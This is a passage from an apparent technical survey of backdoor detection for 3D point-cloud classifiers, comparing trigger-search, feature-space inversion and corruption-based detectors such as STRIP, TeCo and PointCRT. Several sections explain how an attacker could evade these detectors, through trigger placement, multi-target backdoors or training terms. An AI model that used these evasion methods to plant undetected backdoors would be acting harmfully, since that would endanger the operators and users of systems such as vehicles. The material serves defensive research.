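The number of classes is one of them. The attack paper also tested KITTI, a set of LiDAR street scans that it divided into "vehicle" and "human", and reported success rates between 87 and 100 per cent. With two classes, the detector would have only two scores and would have to exclude at least one before fitting the null distribution, leaving too few to fit a Gamma distribution. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) presents a separate detector for classifiers with two classes. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which applies a similar p-value to language models, switches to a fixed threshold when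 there are too few classes. Either idea might be adapted to point clouds, but to set a fixed distance threshold, the defender would need to know what distances are normal for the type of object and sensor.

The detector would have a similar problem with a trigger that works on every class, like the ball in PointBA-I. It runs only one search per class, so if the searches from all 39 other classes led to the attacker's target, it would exclude 39 of its 40 scores. The image detector avoids this problem by searching every pair of classes, which would leave 1,521 of its 1,560 scores after the same exclusion. A defender who checked which target each search led to would probably notice that nearly all of them led to the same one, but the published decision rule does not use this information.

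An attacker who knew the method could also choose the trigger's position to defeat it. Putting the cluster where the target class usually has points would reduce r_t and make the backdoor look intrinsic. The attacker's optimisation may already tend toward such positions, since it searches for places where an added point makes the source shapes look more like the target. Moving the cluster farther away would increase r_s. In the attack paper, Xiang and colleagues found that success rates generally rose as they allowed more distant positions, and that the main drawback for the attacker was that the cluster might fall outside the box the system cuts out around each object. They tested the detector only against triggers placed with one setting of this trade-off.

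A backdoor that needs two clusters in different places at once would be harder to find, because a single probe could not activate it. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a precedent in vision transformers, where backdoors respond only to a combination of features. Neural Cleanse found large patches that led to many different labels, so the true target label no longer stood out, and limiting it to small patches did not help.

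It is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has repeated the 3D experiment. Later work on point clouds has focused more on other defences. For example, the review of defences in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* covers random rotations, tests on corrupted or blended inputs, analysis of internal features and maps of influential regions, but no search for trigger positions.

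## Can the same search find a rotation, a deformation or a trigger with many targets?

A search for one added point can find an inserted ball because both the point and the ball add feature values to the pool from which the network takes its maxima. A geometric trigger changes the values already there, and an added point usually cannot reproduce that change.

Max pooling explains why. Adding a point can raise a channel's maximum but never lower it. A rotation moves every point, so it raises some maxima and lowers others. Suppose rotating the four-point example changes its maxima from (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.9, 0.8). A probe point could produce (0.9, 0.9, 0.8), but no position would lower the first channel to 0.6. The search therefore cannot activate a backdoor that depends on that low value. If the backdoor depends only on the raised values, some position might work by luck, but the detector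 needs one position that works for nine clouds out of ten, and a rotation moves each chair's points to different places.

The argument is weaker for PointNet++, DGCNN and the complete PointNet, because in these networks an added point can also lower the features of other points. Still, nothing suggests that adding one point would reproduce the effect of a rotation.

The detector would still find a position for most classes and calculate a p-value. The scores would probably look like those of a clean model, so it would report no backdoor. This is an inference, because Xiang and colleagues tested only inserted clusters, but results from image classifiers are consistent with it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues tested an earlier search method, K-arm, on backdoored models. K-arm detected the backdoor in all 20 models whose trigger was a small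 patch, 9 of 20 whose trigger was a slight warp of the image, and none of 20 whose trigger was a colour filter.

### Searching for a transformation

A defender could keep the structure of the search and replace the probe with a transformation T_θ, where θ stands for its settings:

l(θ) = Σ [h(s | T_θ(X)) − max_{k≠s} h(k | T_θ(X))] + λ · size(θ).

An unusually small transformation that gives most shapes of a class the same wrong label would be the sign of a backdoor. The claims below about whether such searches are feasible are inferences from the attacks' formulas, except where a measurement is named.

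**A fixed rotation.** If the axis is known, the defender has only one angle, θ, to find and can try every whole degree. With 40 classes and ten clouds per class, this takes 144,000 predictions and no gradients, while the class-level searches for a point take up to 12 million predictions, each with a gradient. If the axis is unknown, there are three angles to find. Trying each from −20° to 20° in steps of 5° gives 729 combinations, or about 290,000 predictions.

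The search would raise false alarms on clean models that are sensitive to rotation, as they plausibly are when all their training shapes face the same way. Gao and colleagues do not report how clean models label rotated shapes, but one of their experiments gives a rough idea. They trained four networks on poisoned ModelNet40 data with outlier removal and random rotations of up to 20°, which largely prevented the backdoor from forming. These networks assigned 4 to 11 per cent of shapes with the 10° trigger to the target class, far below the 90 per cent that the point search requires. A clean network trained without rotated shapes could be more sensitive.

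The direction of the turn may help to distinguish a planted trigger from a clean model's ordinary errors on turned objects. Many objects are symmetrical from left to right, so turning one by 10° to either side gives two shapes that are mirror images of each other. A clean model should misclassify both about equally often, whereas a planted trigger should work much better in one direction. The search would fail on round objects such as vases, which look almost the same after a turn about their axis, so the defender should compare results from many classes.

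For an affine trigger like NRBdoor, the search covers the nine entries of a matrix A. Gradient descent can easily optimize them, and the natural measure of the trigger's size is ‖A − I‖, the distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves the shape unchanged. The NRBdoor matrix given earlier is 0.26 from the identity and a 10° rotation is 0.25 from it, so one search could cover both.

This measure treats very different changes as equal. Enlarging a shape by 15 per cent also gives a distance of 0.26, yet it would not affect a classifier that rescales its inputs. Stretching is a more serious problem, because some categories differ mainly in their proportions. A modest stretch might make a night stand look very like a wardrobe, and a clean model would be right to change its label. The defender would need to know how large a matrix change is normally needed to move a shape from one class to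 another, for each pair of classes.

**A local deformation.** IRBA looks more complicated, but its formula simplifies. Each anchor's transformation has the form RS(x − a) + a, so their weighted average is

x̂ = RS(x − ā(x)) + ā(x),

where ā(x) is the weighted average of the anchors, with the nearest counting most. The search needs only an angle, a scale and a bandwidth, which all have gradients, and a few trial values for the number of anchors. The anchors themselves are a complication. The attack picks them by starting from a random point on the shape, so the same settings can bend one chair in two different ways. A defender would have to average over several draws.

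The search may also have to come close to the attacker's settings. Gao and colleagues used an angle of 5° and a scale of 5, then tested a trainer who had guessed the type of deformation and applied it to the training shapes at random settings. The attack still succeeded 81 to 91 per cent of the time with angles from −5° to 5° and scales from 1 to 5. Doubling the limits reduced this to between 55 and 80 per cent. The attacker's settings lie at the edge of the narrower range and well inside the wider one. The network apparently learned to distinguish the attacker's deformation from milder versions of it, so a search confined to mild settings could miss the backdoor.

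iBA changes each shape differently, and only the weights of its autoencoder stay constant. A defender could train a generator network to alter shapes so that the suspect model changes their labels. But a generator with enough freedom can also turn a chair into something that a clean model would call a toilet, so success would be little evidence of a backdoor unless the change were tightly limited.

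A defender could pass clean shapes through several existing autoencoders and check whether the suspect model gives most of the results the same label. This would take less computation, but it would work only if different autoencoders leave similar traces. In a related experiment, Bian and colleagues rebuilt every shape in a poisoned ModelNet10 training set with a generator, kept the labels, and trained a network on the results.

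| Defender's generator | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRBA, the wrong type | 96.9 | 91.6 |
| A diffusion-based autoencoder | 21.6 | 93.4 |
| The attacker's design, trained with a different loss | 5.6 | 71.1 |
| The attacker's autoencoder at half intensity | 18.0 | 88.9 |
| The attacker's autoencoder | 2.1 | 76.3 |

A roughly similar generator was enough to weaken the attack, but it might not activate the backdoor. The diffusion-based autoencoder also reduced the success rate of a rotation trigger to 2.8 per cent and that of IRBA to 6.5 per cent, so it may work mainly by damaging whatever trigger is present.

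Even the right type of autoencoder could cause false alarms. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that theirs reproduces details such as chair and table legs poorly, and a clean model might well mislabel a chair without legs. The search would also tend to find a weaker distortion than the planted one, since 40 per cent of full intensity was enough for the attack to work on PointNet++ and DGCNN.

**Spectral and other triggers.** SPBA adds the same 96 numbers to the frequency components of every patch. Searching for them seems manageable only if the defender uses the same patches and numerical conventions as the attacker. The conventions matter because an eigenvector has no fixed sign, and reversing one reverses the displacement it contributes. UAtt3D has no setting to optimise, but a defender could resample clean shapes evenly and check the labels. For an SRBA-style trigger that shifts reflected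 intensity by a constant, the defender would need to find only one number, provided the search includes that feature.

### Inversion in feature space

All these searches require the defender to guess the type of trigger. FeatureRE, a method for images that Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022, avoids much of this guesswork. It assumes that the trigger has a constant effect inside the network, even if the visible change differs from image to image.

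The idea came from work on backdoored image classifiers. Wang and colleagues identified the 3 per cent of units in a late layer that contributed most to the backdoor. They found that most triggered images produced similar activations in those units, whatever the images showed. They argue that a trigger must have this effect to work regardless of an image's content.

FeatureRE splits the model into a first part A, which converts an input into features, and a second part B, which converts the features into a label. It then searches for two things together: a network F that alters images, and a mask m that selects some of the features. For a supposed target y, it minimises the classification error of

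B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t), where t is the average of m·A(F(x)) over the clean images.

In other words, it takes the features of a clean image, overwrites the selected ones with the values that altered images typically produce, and checks whether the label becomes y. Three limits keep the search from finding trivial answers:

- The altered image F(x) must stay close to x.
- The selected features must vary little from one altered image to the next.
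- The mask may cover at most about 5 per cent of the features.

FeatureRE does not require F to add the same pattern to every image. It reports a backdoor if overwriting the features changes the label of more than 80 per cent of the images, and it uses a further test to separate planted triggers from natural weaknesses.

The next table shows how many of 20 backdoored models each method detected for each type of trigger. All the models were ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

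| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warp | Generated separately for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

FeatureRE raised one false alarm among the 20 clean models in each comparison. It used ten clean images per class, and its accuracy fell sharply with fewer. A scan took about nine minutes for ten classes and two and a half hours for 200. An attacker who controls training can weaken FeatureRE. When Wang and colleagues added a training term that made the trigger's features depend on the rest of the image, detection accuracy fell from 98 to 65 per cent. The attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, although the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 94 to 87 per cent.

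The warp and the separately generated triggers are the closest image counterparts of IRBA and iBA, so the method is an obvious candidate for point clouds. In PointNet, the features could be the 1,024 pooled values, and a 5 per cent mask would select 51 of them. A network that moves points would have to replace the one that alters images. The limit on the change would also need a new definition, because an altered cloud may have no point-by-point match with the original.

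The usual substitute is Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point in one cloud is from the nearest point in the other. It varies widely among the known triggers. On ModelNet40, Gao and colleagues measured distances (in hundredths) of 0.13 for the 10° rotation, 0.52 for IRBA and 1.14 for the ball. A limit loose enough to allow the ball would also allow changes almost nine times the size of the rotation, and a clean model might fail under many of those.

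It is also uncertain whether geometric triggers produce constant activations in a point-cloud network. An inserted cluster should do so in a simple PointNet, because its points set the same maxima in every shape whenever their features exceed those of the shape's own points. Nothing similar guarantees constant activations for a rotation. The assumption therefore seems safest for triggers that a point search can already find. Bian and colleagues also report that iBA at 20 per cent intensity or less barely changed the features in their visualisations but still succeeded at a considerable rate.

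Wang and colleagues tested only images, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied their method to 3D data. *CloudFort* (2024), which proposes a defence that divides clouds into regions, calls backdoor defence for point clouds largely underexplored and cites the detector by Xiang and colleagues as the reverse-engineering approach. No newer trigger search for 3D data from 2025 or 2026 was found, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

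### One sphere, several targets

*STONE* uses inserted points, which a position search can find in principle, but its backdoor has several target labels. The attacker inserts a small sphere of fixed size, and its position determines the label. In one version with four targets, the first sphere is centred at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95), close to a corner of a box with sides of length 1 around the object. The second is close to the opposite corner, and the other two are near the midpoints of the two vertical edges that touch neither corner. An algorithm spaces the positions widely so that they do not interfere with each other.

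On ModelNet40, 98 poisoned shapes, or about 25 per target, gave an average success rate of 94.4 per cent against PointNet. A second design, with two spheres for each target, reached 99.4 per cent.

The positions can coexist because the network responds only near where it learned the trigger. In a separate test, the researchers trained a backdoor with the sphere at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and then moved it towards the opposite corner. Success fell from about 100 per cent to about 5 per cent at a reported distance of 0.26. The true distance may be larger, since the paper's distances do not match its coordinates. It lists (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) at 0.26, but that point is 0.35 from the original position. *STONE* also gives a theoretical argument for the decline, but the argument assumes a similarity function that falls with distance, so the experiment is better evidence.

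*STONE* tests only outlier removal as a defence. What would happen to the position detector has to be worked out from its rules.

For each class, the detector's search accepts any position that changes nine labels out of ten. In a STONE model with four targets, all four positions should pass this test for almost every class, and the search should settle on the one nearest to that class's shapes. The search would therefore find different targets for different classes, but the detector's null distribution leaves out the classes for only one of those targets.

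Suppose that the 40 classes split evenly. The detector excludes ten and treats the other 30 as examples of normal behaviour. This leaves enough scores to fit a distribution, unlike when all classes have a single target, but a planted trigger produced every one of those scores. If the top score is at the 95th percentile of the fitted distribution, p = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, and the detector raises no alarm.

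The similarity score w would also be misleading. Searches on individual clouds should agree closely in every class, but rescaling w would stretch tiny differences between equally backdoored classes over the whole range from 0 to 1.

Several separate backdoors, each with its own source class and target, would also make detection harder. In an invented example, 36 clean classes have scores averaging 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and four backdoored classes each score 4.5. If the detector excluded all four, p would be practically zero. If it excludes only one, the other three widen the null distribution, and p rises to about 0.04 if the defender fits the Gamma curve by maximum likelihood, or 0.47 if the defender matches its mean and variance. Three unexcluded scores can therefore be enough to hide an obvious attack.

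A defender could look at the recovered positions as well as the scores. In a STONE model, the 40 searches should end near a few shared positions, each leading consistently to one label. In a clean model, the positions should be more scattered, though related classes such as tables and desks may share a weakness.

A single probe may still work against the two-sphere design. The placement algorithm gives each target its own pair of locations, so either sphere is enough to identify the target, and the network doesn't need to learn that both must be present. Nobody has reported how often one sphere of a pair works alone. If it rarely does, the defender could search with two probes, over six coordinates instead of three.

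FeatureRE avoids the exclusion problem because it judges each possible target against fixed thresholds instead of comparing it with the others. Wang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers in which the trigger made the model label each class as the next one in the list. FeatureRE detected nine of the ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones.

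## Can corrupting an input reveal that it carries a trigger?

A defender who cannot guess the type of trigger can instead corrupt each incoming input and see how the prediction changes. This works only if predictions for triggered inputs change differently from those for clean ones, and researchers disagree about which way they differ.

### Blending inputs

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with each of N clean images drawn at random from a held-out set. If a clean photo of a dog is blended with a photo of a truck, the model's prediction should be uncertain. If the dog photo carries a trigger, such as a sticker, the blend usually still shows the sticker, and the model confidently predicts the attacker's class whatever the other image contains.

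STRIP measures this confidence with entropy. If yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n, then

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and H is the average of Hₙ over the N blends.

Hₙ is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and 3.32 when it spreads it evenly over ten classes. STRIP flags the input when H is low.

The formula for H averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions, although Gao, Xu and colleagues describe H as a measure of how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend. If a model confidently labelled four blends of a digit as 3, 5, 0 and 8, H would be close to 0 even though the labels differ. An overconfident model could therefore cause false alarms on clean inputs.

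The defender needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. They measure H for a set of clean images, fit a normal distribution to the values, and choose a false-alarm rate. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent put the threshold at 0.28. None of the 2,000 triggered images scored above it. In a test on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, 1.85 per cent of triggered images went undetected at the same false-alarm rate. These tests used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough on a set of road signs.

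STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image. Gao, Xu and colleagues also planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and only occasionally on the others. They concluded that STRIP would probably fail against such a backdoor unless the defender had triggered examples for comparison. This is a concern for point clouds because PCBA attackers poison only one source class, although the trigger often works on others too.

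A defender can adapt STRIP to point clouds by superimposing a clean cloud on the incoming one and classifying all the points together. In a simple PointNet, the pooled value in each channel is then the larger of the two clouds' values. An inserted ball that sets the maximum in a few channels will still set it there unless the clean cloud has higher values, so the model should still predict the target class. But the clean cloud can raise values that a rotation trigger has lowered, so blending suits insertion triggers best. Consistent with this, *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* reports that STRIP separated the ball trigger from clean inputs but not SRBA, which shifts feature values such as reflected intensity.

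A clean cloud with unusually high values in many channels could also dominate its blends, just as a ball does, and set off a false alarm.

### Comparing types of corruption

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, corrupt the image instead of blending it. Their method, TeCo, applies 15 common types of image corruption at five levels of severity each. For each type, it records the lowest level that changes the predicted label, or 6 if none does. The image's score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and TeCo flags the image if the score is high.

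Liu and colleagues chose this score after measuring how corruption affected backdoored models. Accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate for most corruption types. The attack's success rate on triggered images varied much more, because some corruptions destroyed the trigger at low severity and others left it working even at the highest severity.

TeCo uses only predicted labels and needs no clean data. Its average AUC across seven attacks and five image datasets was 0.94, against about 0.69 for STRIP. But a defender without data has no good way to choose the detection threshold. With a threshold of 1 for every model and attack, TeCo was correct in about 79 per cent of cases.

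An attacker who controls training can teach the model to react to corruption in the same way whether or not the trigger is present. For a simple patch, this lowered TeCo's AUC from 0.91 to 0.58, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 92 to 51 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades TeCo loses performance. The loss was small for SSBA, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while clean accuracy fell only from 93 to 90 per cent and the attack success rate from 97 to 92 per cent. The evasion was less reliable on two other datasets, where TeCo still had an AUC of 0.91 against the same attack.

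### How clean point clouds react to corruption

Several members of the TeCo team then helped build a detector for point clouds, described in *PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, ACM Multimedia 2023). *PointCRT* reports that the existing image methods were not effective on 3D data.

Measurements on models without backdoors suggest why. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied 15 types of corruption to the ModelNet40 test shapes and published the corrupted shapes as ModelNet40-C. The PointCRT code takes its corruptions from ModelNet40-C. The last three columns give error rates in per cent. On uncorrupted shapes, error rates were 9.3% for PointNet, 7.0% for PointNet++ and 7.4% for DGCNN.

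| Corruption | Effect on the cloud | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Keeps only the points visible from one direction | 52.3 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| LiDAR | The same, with the points arranged in scan lines | 54.9 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| Density increase | Makes a few random patches denser | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Density decrease | Makes a few random patches sparser | 11.6 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
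| Cutout | Removes a few random patches | 12.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Uniform noise | Moves every point, with uniformly distributed noise | 12.4 | 20.4 | 14.6 |
| Gaussian noise | Moves every point, with normally distributed noise | 14.4 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Impulse noise | Moves a small share of the points a long way | 29.1 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| Upsampling | Adds points close to existing ones | 14.0 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
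| Background | Scatters new points in the box around the shape | 93.6 | 18.6 | 53.1 |
| Rotation | Turns the shape by up to 15° about the three axes | 36.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| Shear | Slants the shape in the horizontal plane | 25.4 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Free-form deformation | Bends the space around the shape using a grid | 21.3 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| RBF deformation | Bends the shape smoothly around control points | 18.6 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
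| Inverse RBF deformation | The same, with a different weighting of distance | 17.8 | 15.4 | 14.0 |

Thirteen of the types have five levels of severity, and the error rate rises with each level. For occlusion and LiDAR, Sun and colleagues used five viewing angles instead, because they found severity hard to define. For example, *Benchmark Details* for PointCloud-C, a separate benchmark, lists random rotation limits of 6°, 12°, 18°, 24° and 30°, and Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01.

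PointNet's error rate ranges from 10.5 per cent when density is increased to 93.6 per cent when background points are added. A clean chair will therefore probably keep its label at every level of increased density but lose it at the first or second level of background points. TeCo would treat this difference as a sign of a trigger, because its rule relies on clean inputs reacting similarly to most corruptions, which they don't with PointNet.

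### PointCRT step by step

*PointCRT* instead relies on the robustness of clean samples staying fairly stable across backdoored models. Adding background points may affect the classification of a clean chair quite differently from shearing it, but each corruption should have much the same effect in every model. The detector can therefore learn what is normal for each corruption separately.

It processes an input X as follows.

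1. Classify X and store the predicted label.
2. Apply the first type of corruption to X at level 1 and classify the result. If the label is unchanged, apply the corruption to X at level 2, and so on.
3. Record the lowest level that changes the label. (An input whose label never changes needs a value above the top level, such as TeCo's 6.)
4. Repeat this for each of the K types. The K numbers form the corruption robustness score, v = (v₁, …, v_K).
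5. Pass v to a nonlinear classifier, which decides whether the input carries a trigger.

The code's instructions do not list which of the 15 corruption types it uses. Occlusion and LiDAR would be awkward to apply at run time, because Sun and colleagues compute them from the original CAD surface and a defender has only the points. The viewing angles used for these two corruptions also have no natural order from mild to severe.

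The next table shows two invented scores for the other 13 types, one for a clean chair and one for the same chair with an inserted ball that makes PointNet label it as a toilet.

| Corruption | Clean chair | Chair with ball |
|---|---|---|
| Density increase | 6 | 6 |
| Density decrease | 6 | 5 |
| Cutout | 5 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 6 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 6 |
| Impulse noise | 3 | 6 |
| Upsampling | 6 | 6 |
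| Background | 1 | 6 |
| Rotation | 4 | 2 |
| Shear | 5 | 4 |
| Free-form deformation | 5 | 4 |
| RBF deformation | 6 | 5 |
| Inverse RBF deformation | 6 | 5 |

Both columns add up to 64, so on average the two inputs are equally robust. The standard deviation is 1.44 for the clean chair and 1.27 for the triggered one, so TeCo would rate the clean chair as more suspicious. The two inputs differ in which corruptions they withstand. In this example, scattered background points leave the ball's high feature values in place, so the triggered chair's predicted label stays the same, while a small rotation changes the label by moving the ball away from the position the network has learned. A classifier could separate the two inputs with a rule such as "raise an alarm if the background score is at least 4 and the rotation score is at most 2".

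Decision trees learn rules of this kind. The PointCRT code requires XGBoost, a library that combines many small decision trees, so PointCRT probably uses it as its classifier.

With 13 types of corruption at five levels each, one input takes at most 66 predictions, including the original. Using all 15 types would raise this to 76. Stopping each type at the first change of label reduces the number to 59 for each of the two invented inputs. If a scanner makes ten sweeps a second and sees 20 objects in each, the classifier would have to make up to 13,200 predictions a second instead of 200. The delay grows more slowly than the number of predictions, because hardware can process several copies at once. Gao, Xu and colleagues measured 4.6 milliseconds for one image and 6.0 for a batch of ten. But stopping early saves less when the copies run together, and the deformations also take time.

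A defender might save more by using fewer severity levels. TeCo's average AUC hardly changed on most of its image datasets when Liu and colleagues lowered the maximum severity from five. It is unclear whether this would work for point clouds.

The score can vary between runs because Cutout removes random patches. At the same level, it may delete the ball in one run and miss it in the next. Averaging over several runs would give a steadier score but multiply the number of predictions.

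### Training the detector, and its results

TeCo needs no data and STRIP needs only clean data, but PointCRT's classifier must learn to tell clean scores from triggered ones, which normally takes labelled examples of both. The published instructions involve generating triggered shapes with PCBA, training a backdoored model on them, and running the detector on that model. This works for a researcher who planted the backdoor and so has triggered examples, which a defender with someone else's model lacks.

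The defender could train several backdoored models with known triggers, train a classifier on their scores for clean and triggered shapes, and apply it to the suspect model. If clean scores are as stable as Hu and colleagues report, those used for training should resemble the suspect model's. However, an unknown trigger may not produce scores like those of the known ones. Alternatively, the defender could model only the clean scores and flag anything unusual, which needs no triggered examples but would probably catch fewer triggers.

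*PointCRT* describes the method as making no assumption about the trigger. This is true of the score, which the detector computes the same way for any input, but it is true of the trained classifier only if the classifier also works on triggers absent from its training examples.

The reported averages are an AUC above 0.934 and an F1 score above 0.864, with an improvement of 18 to 28 per cent on ModelNet40. In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, an F1 of 0.864 could mean that the detector misjudges 13.6 per cent of each, so about one clean object in seven would cause a false alarm.

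An average can also hide weak results for particular attacks. TeCo's average AUC for one image network on CIFAR-10 was 0.88, but the individual results ranged from 0.68 for a plain patch to 0.96 for a learned, nearly invisible trigger. In 3D, the architecture could matter as much as the attack. Background points cause errors on 94 per cent of shapes in PointNet and 19 per cent in PointNet++, so a score of 1 for that corruption is normal in PointNet but suspicious in PointNet++. Clean scores can therefore be stable only across models with similar architectures, and a defender would need a separate classifier for each type of architecture.

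### Do triggers survive corruption better than ordinary features?

STRIP works only if a trigger keeps working when the defender damages the rest of the input. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* attributes the same assumption to PointCRT. Gao, Xia and Pan (2025), in *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds*, argue instead that triggers are more vulnerable to corruption because they are small, and that triggered samples lie closer to the model's decision boundary than clean ones. The same corruption is therefore more likely to return a triggered sample to its original class than to make the model mislabel a clean sample.

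The four-point example from the first section shows how both can happen. The clean cloud scores 1.7 for "chair" and 1.4 for "toilet". Deleting p₁ lowers the chair score to 1.3 and changes the label. Adding a fifth point with a value of 1.5 in the third channel raises the toilet score to 3.0. This triggered cloud keeps its "toilet" label when any one of the original points is deleted, so it is more robust to those deletions than the clean cloud. Deleting the fifth point changes the label back to "chair".

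Now suppose the fifth point has a value of 0.9. The toilet score is then 1.8, which is 0.1 above the chair score, while the clean cloud had a margin of 0.3. This trigger also changes the label, but noise that lowers the point's value by 0.06 undoes the change. Whether a triggered sample is closer to the boundary than a clean one therefore depends on how strongly the network has learned the trigger, and may differ between attacks.

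Some of the evidence that triggers are fragile comes from altering inputs during training, and so doesn't address run-time detection, where the network has already learned the trigger. Gao and colleagues, who designed IRBA, weakened a rotation backdoor by rotating shapes at random during training. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* reports that, in tests on street scans, removing outliers during training reduced the success rate of an inserted-ball trigger from 99.9 per cent to nearly zero.

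TeCo's measurements are more directly relevant, although they come from images. They show that the same trigger can be very robust to one corruption and fragile under another. PointCRT can handle both cases because it relies on triggered inputs reacting unusually, which can mean a score that is either too high or too low.

STRIP flags an input only if its entropy stays low under blending, so it can miss triggers that blending breaks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, one attack generated a separate trigger for each image, and STRIP's AUC against it was 0.28 on one CIFAR-10 network, much worse than guessing. Blending broke these triggers, and the triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. Flagging high entropy instead would have given an AUC of 0.72 on the same data, but it would fail against a plain patch, for which STRIP's original rule gave an AUC of 0.79.

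A linear classifier has the same limitation for each corruption. It computes a weighted sum of the scores, so a higher score for a given corruption either always makes an input more suspicious or always makes it less suspicious. Suppose clean shapes score 3 or 4 for Gaussian noise, shapes with a strong trigger score 6, and shapes with a weak trigger score 1. No single threshold separates the clean shapes from both groups. A decision tree can use two thresholds, flagging scores of 2 or below and 5 or above.

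It will do this only if the training examples include both groups. A tree trained on clean shapes and strong triggers would probably set one threshold between 4 and 6 and treat everything below it as clean, including the weak trigger's score of 1. A defender who trains a nonlinear classifier on only one kind of trigger may therefore get a detector as one-sided as STRIP.

Gao, Xia and Pan propose an attack meant to fix the weakness they describe. It uses what they call affinity between categories to influence how a sample's features shift under corruption. It also distorts the decision boundary with methods from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model. They report that the attack has a high success rate and is more robust to corruption than earlier attacks.

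Making a trigger more robust to corruption would not necessarily help an attacker evade PointCRT. If corruption almost never changes the label of a triggered sample, its scores will be unusually high, and a suitable classifier should detect that. To evade detection, the attacker would have to match the scores of clean samples for every corruption type, including those under which clean samples are easily misclassified. With PointNet, for example, adding a few background points is enough to cause misclassification of clean samples, so the trigger would also have to stop working when the defender adds them.

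Gao, Xia and Pan's observation also suggests checking which label a corrupted input changes to, since the PointCRT score uses only when the label changes. Suppose a model classifies a triggered chair as a toilet, but classifies it as a chair whether it is corrupted by noise, shearing or cutout. That agreement may reveal that the input carries a trigger and also identify the object's true class. Different corruptions sometimes change a clean shape's label to the same class too, because models tend to confuse related classes, so a defender would have to measure how often this happens.

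### Scans that a sensor has already degraded

Clean ModelNet40 shapes start undamaged, so a given level of corruption is comparable across them, but real scans are already degraded before the defender corrupts them. *ModelNet40-E* (2025) points out that models trained only on synthetic shapes often generalise poorly to such data. A detector trained on scores from synthetic shapes is likely to generalise poorly too.

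Sensor noise can lower a clean object's score because it combines with the noise the defender adds. If the two are independent and Gaussian, their total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard deviations. Suppose that a clean chair loses its label when the total noise reaches a standard deviation of 0.05, which is level 5 on PointCloud-C's scale. If the sensor has already added noise of 0.03, the defender needs to add only 0.04, because √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the score falls from 5 to 4. With sensor noise of 0.04, it falls to 3. Sensor noise would probably also lower the scores for other corruptions, and the resulting scores could resemble those of an input with a weak trigger.

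Rotation is less predictable. If a car is already turned 10° from the orientation in the training data, turning it further may change the predicted label, but turning it back brings it closer to that orientation. The score then depends on which direction the detector randomly picks.

Missing sides are likely to cause the most false alarms. Sun and colleagues found average error rates of 55 per cent under occlusion and 72 per cent under simulated LiDAR scanning, so the label that the detector stores at the start will often be wrong. A wrong label may be close to the decision boundary, and a slight corruption could then restore the correct one, as Gao, Xia and Pan describe in triggered samples. The alarm would still be useful to a vehicle, because the prediction is unreliable, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of a backdoor.

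A defender can reduce these errors by collecting clean scores from the sensor that the system will use, at various distances and levels of occlusion. They would have to repeat the work after retraining the model, because this can change the scores. Sun and colleagues found that training on mixtures of two shapes lowered the average error rate on corrupted clouds from 26.1 to 18.7 per cent, which would raise the clean scores. Calibration is even harder for models that adapt to incoming data. One method that Sun and colleagues tested updates parts of the network with each batch of inputs, so the clean scores could drift during use. If the detector sent its corrupted copies through the same network, they would add to the drift.

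## Can the trigger points be located inside a suspicious input?

A corruption test gives one result for a whole input. A defender may also want to know which points caused the wrong label, either to delete them and classify the object again or to identify the physical object they came from. Locating these points is a separate task from restoring the correct label, because a method can do either without the other.

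### Counting the channels that a group controls

Max pooling in PointNet leaves a record of which point supplied each pooled value. For a group of points G, a defender can count

c(G) = the number of channels whose maximum comes from a point in G.

To use this as a diagnosis, they would link points that lie close together, pick out any small group with a gap around it, and compare the number of channels it controls with the numbers for similar groups in clean shapes. They would need this comparison because points control channels unevenly even in clean shapes. With 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, 32 points control 32 channels on average, but 32 points at the tip of an aeroplane's wing may control far more channels than 32 points from the middle of the fuselage.

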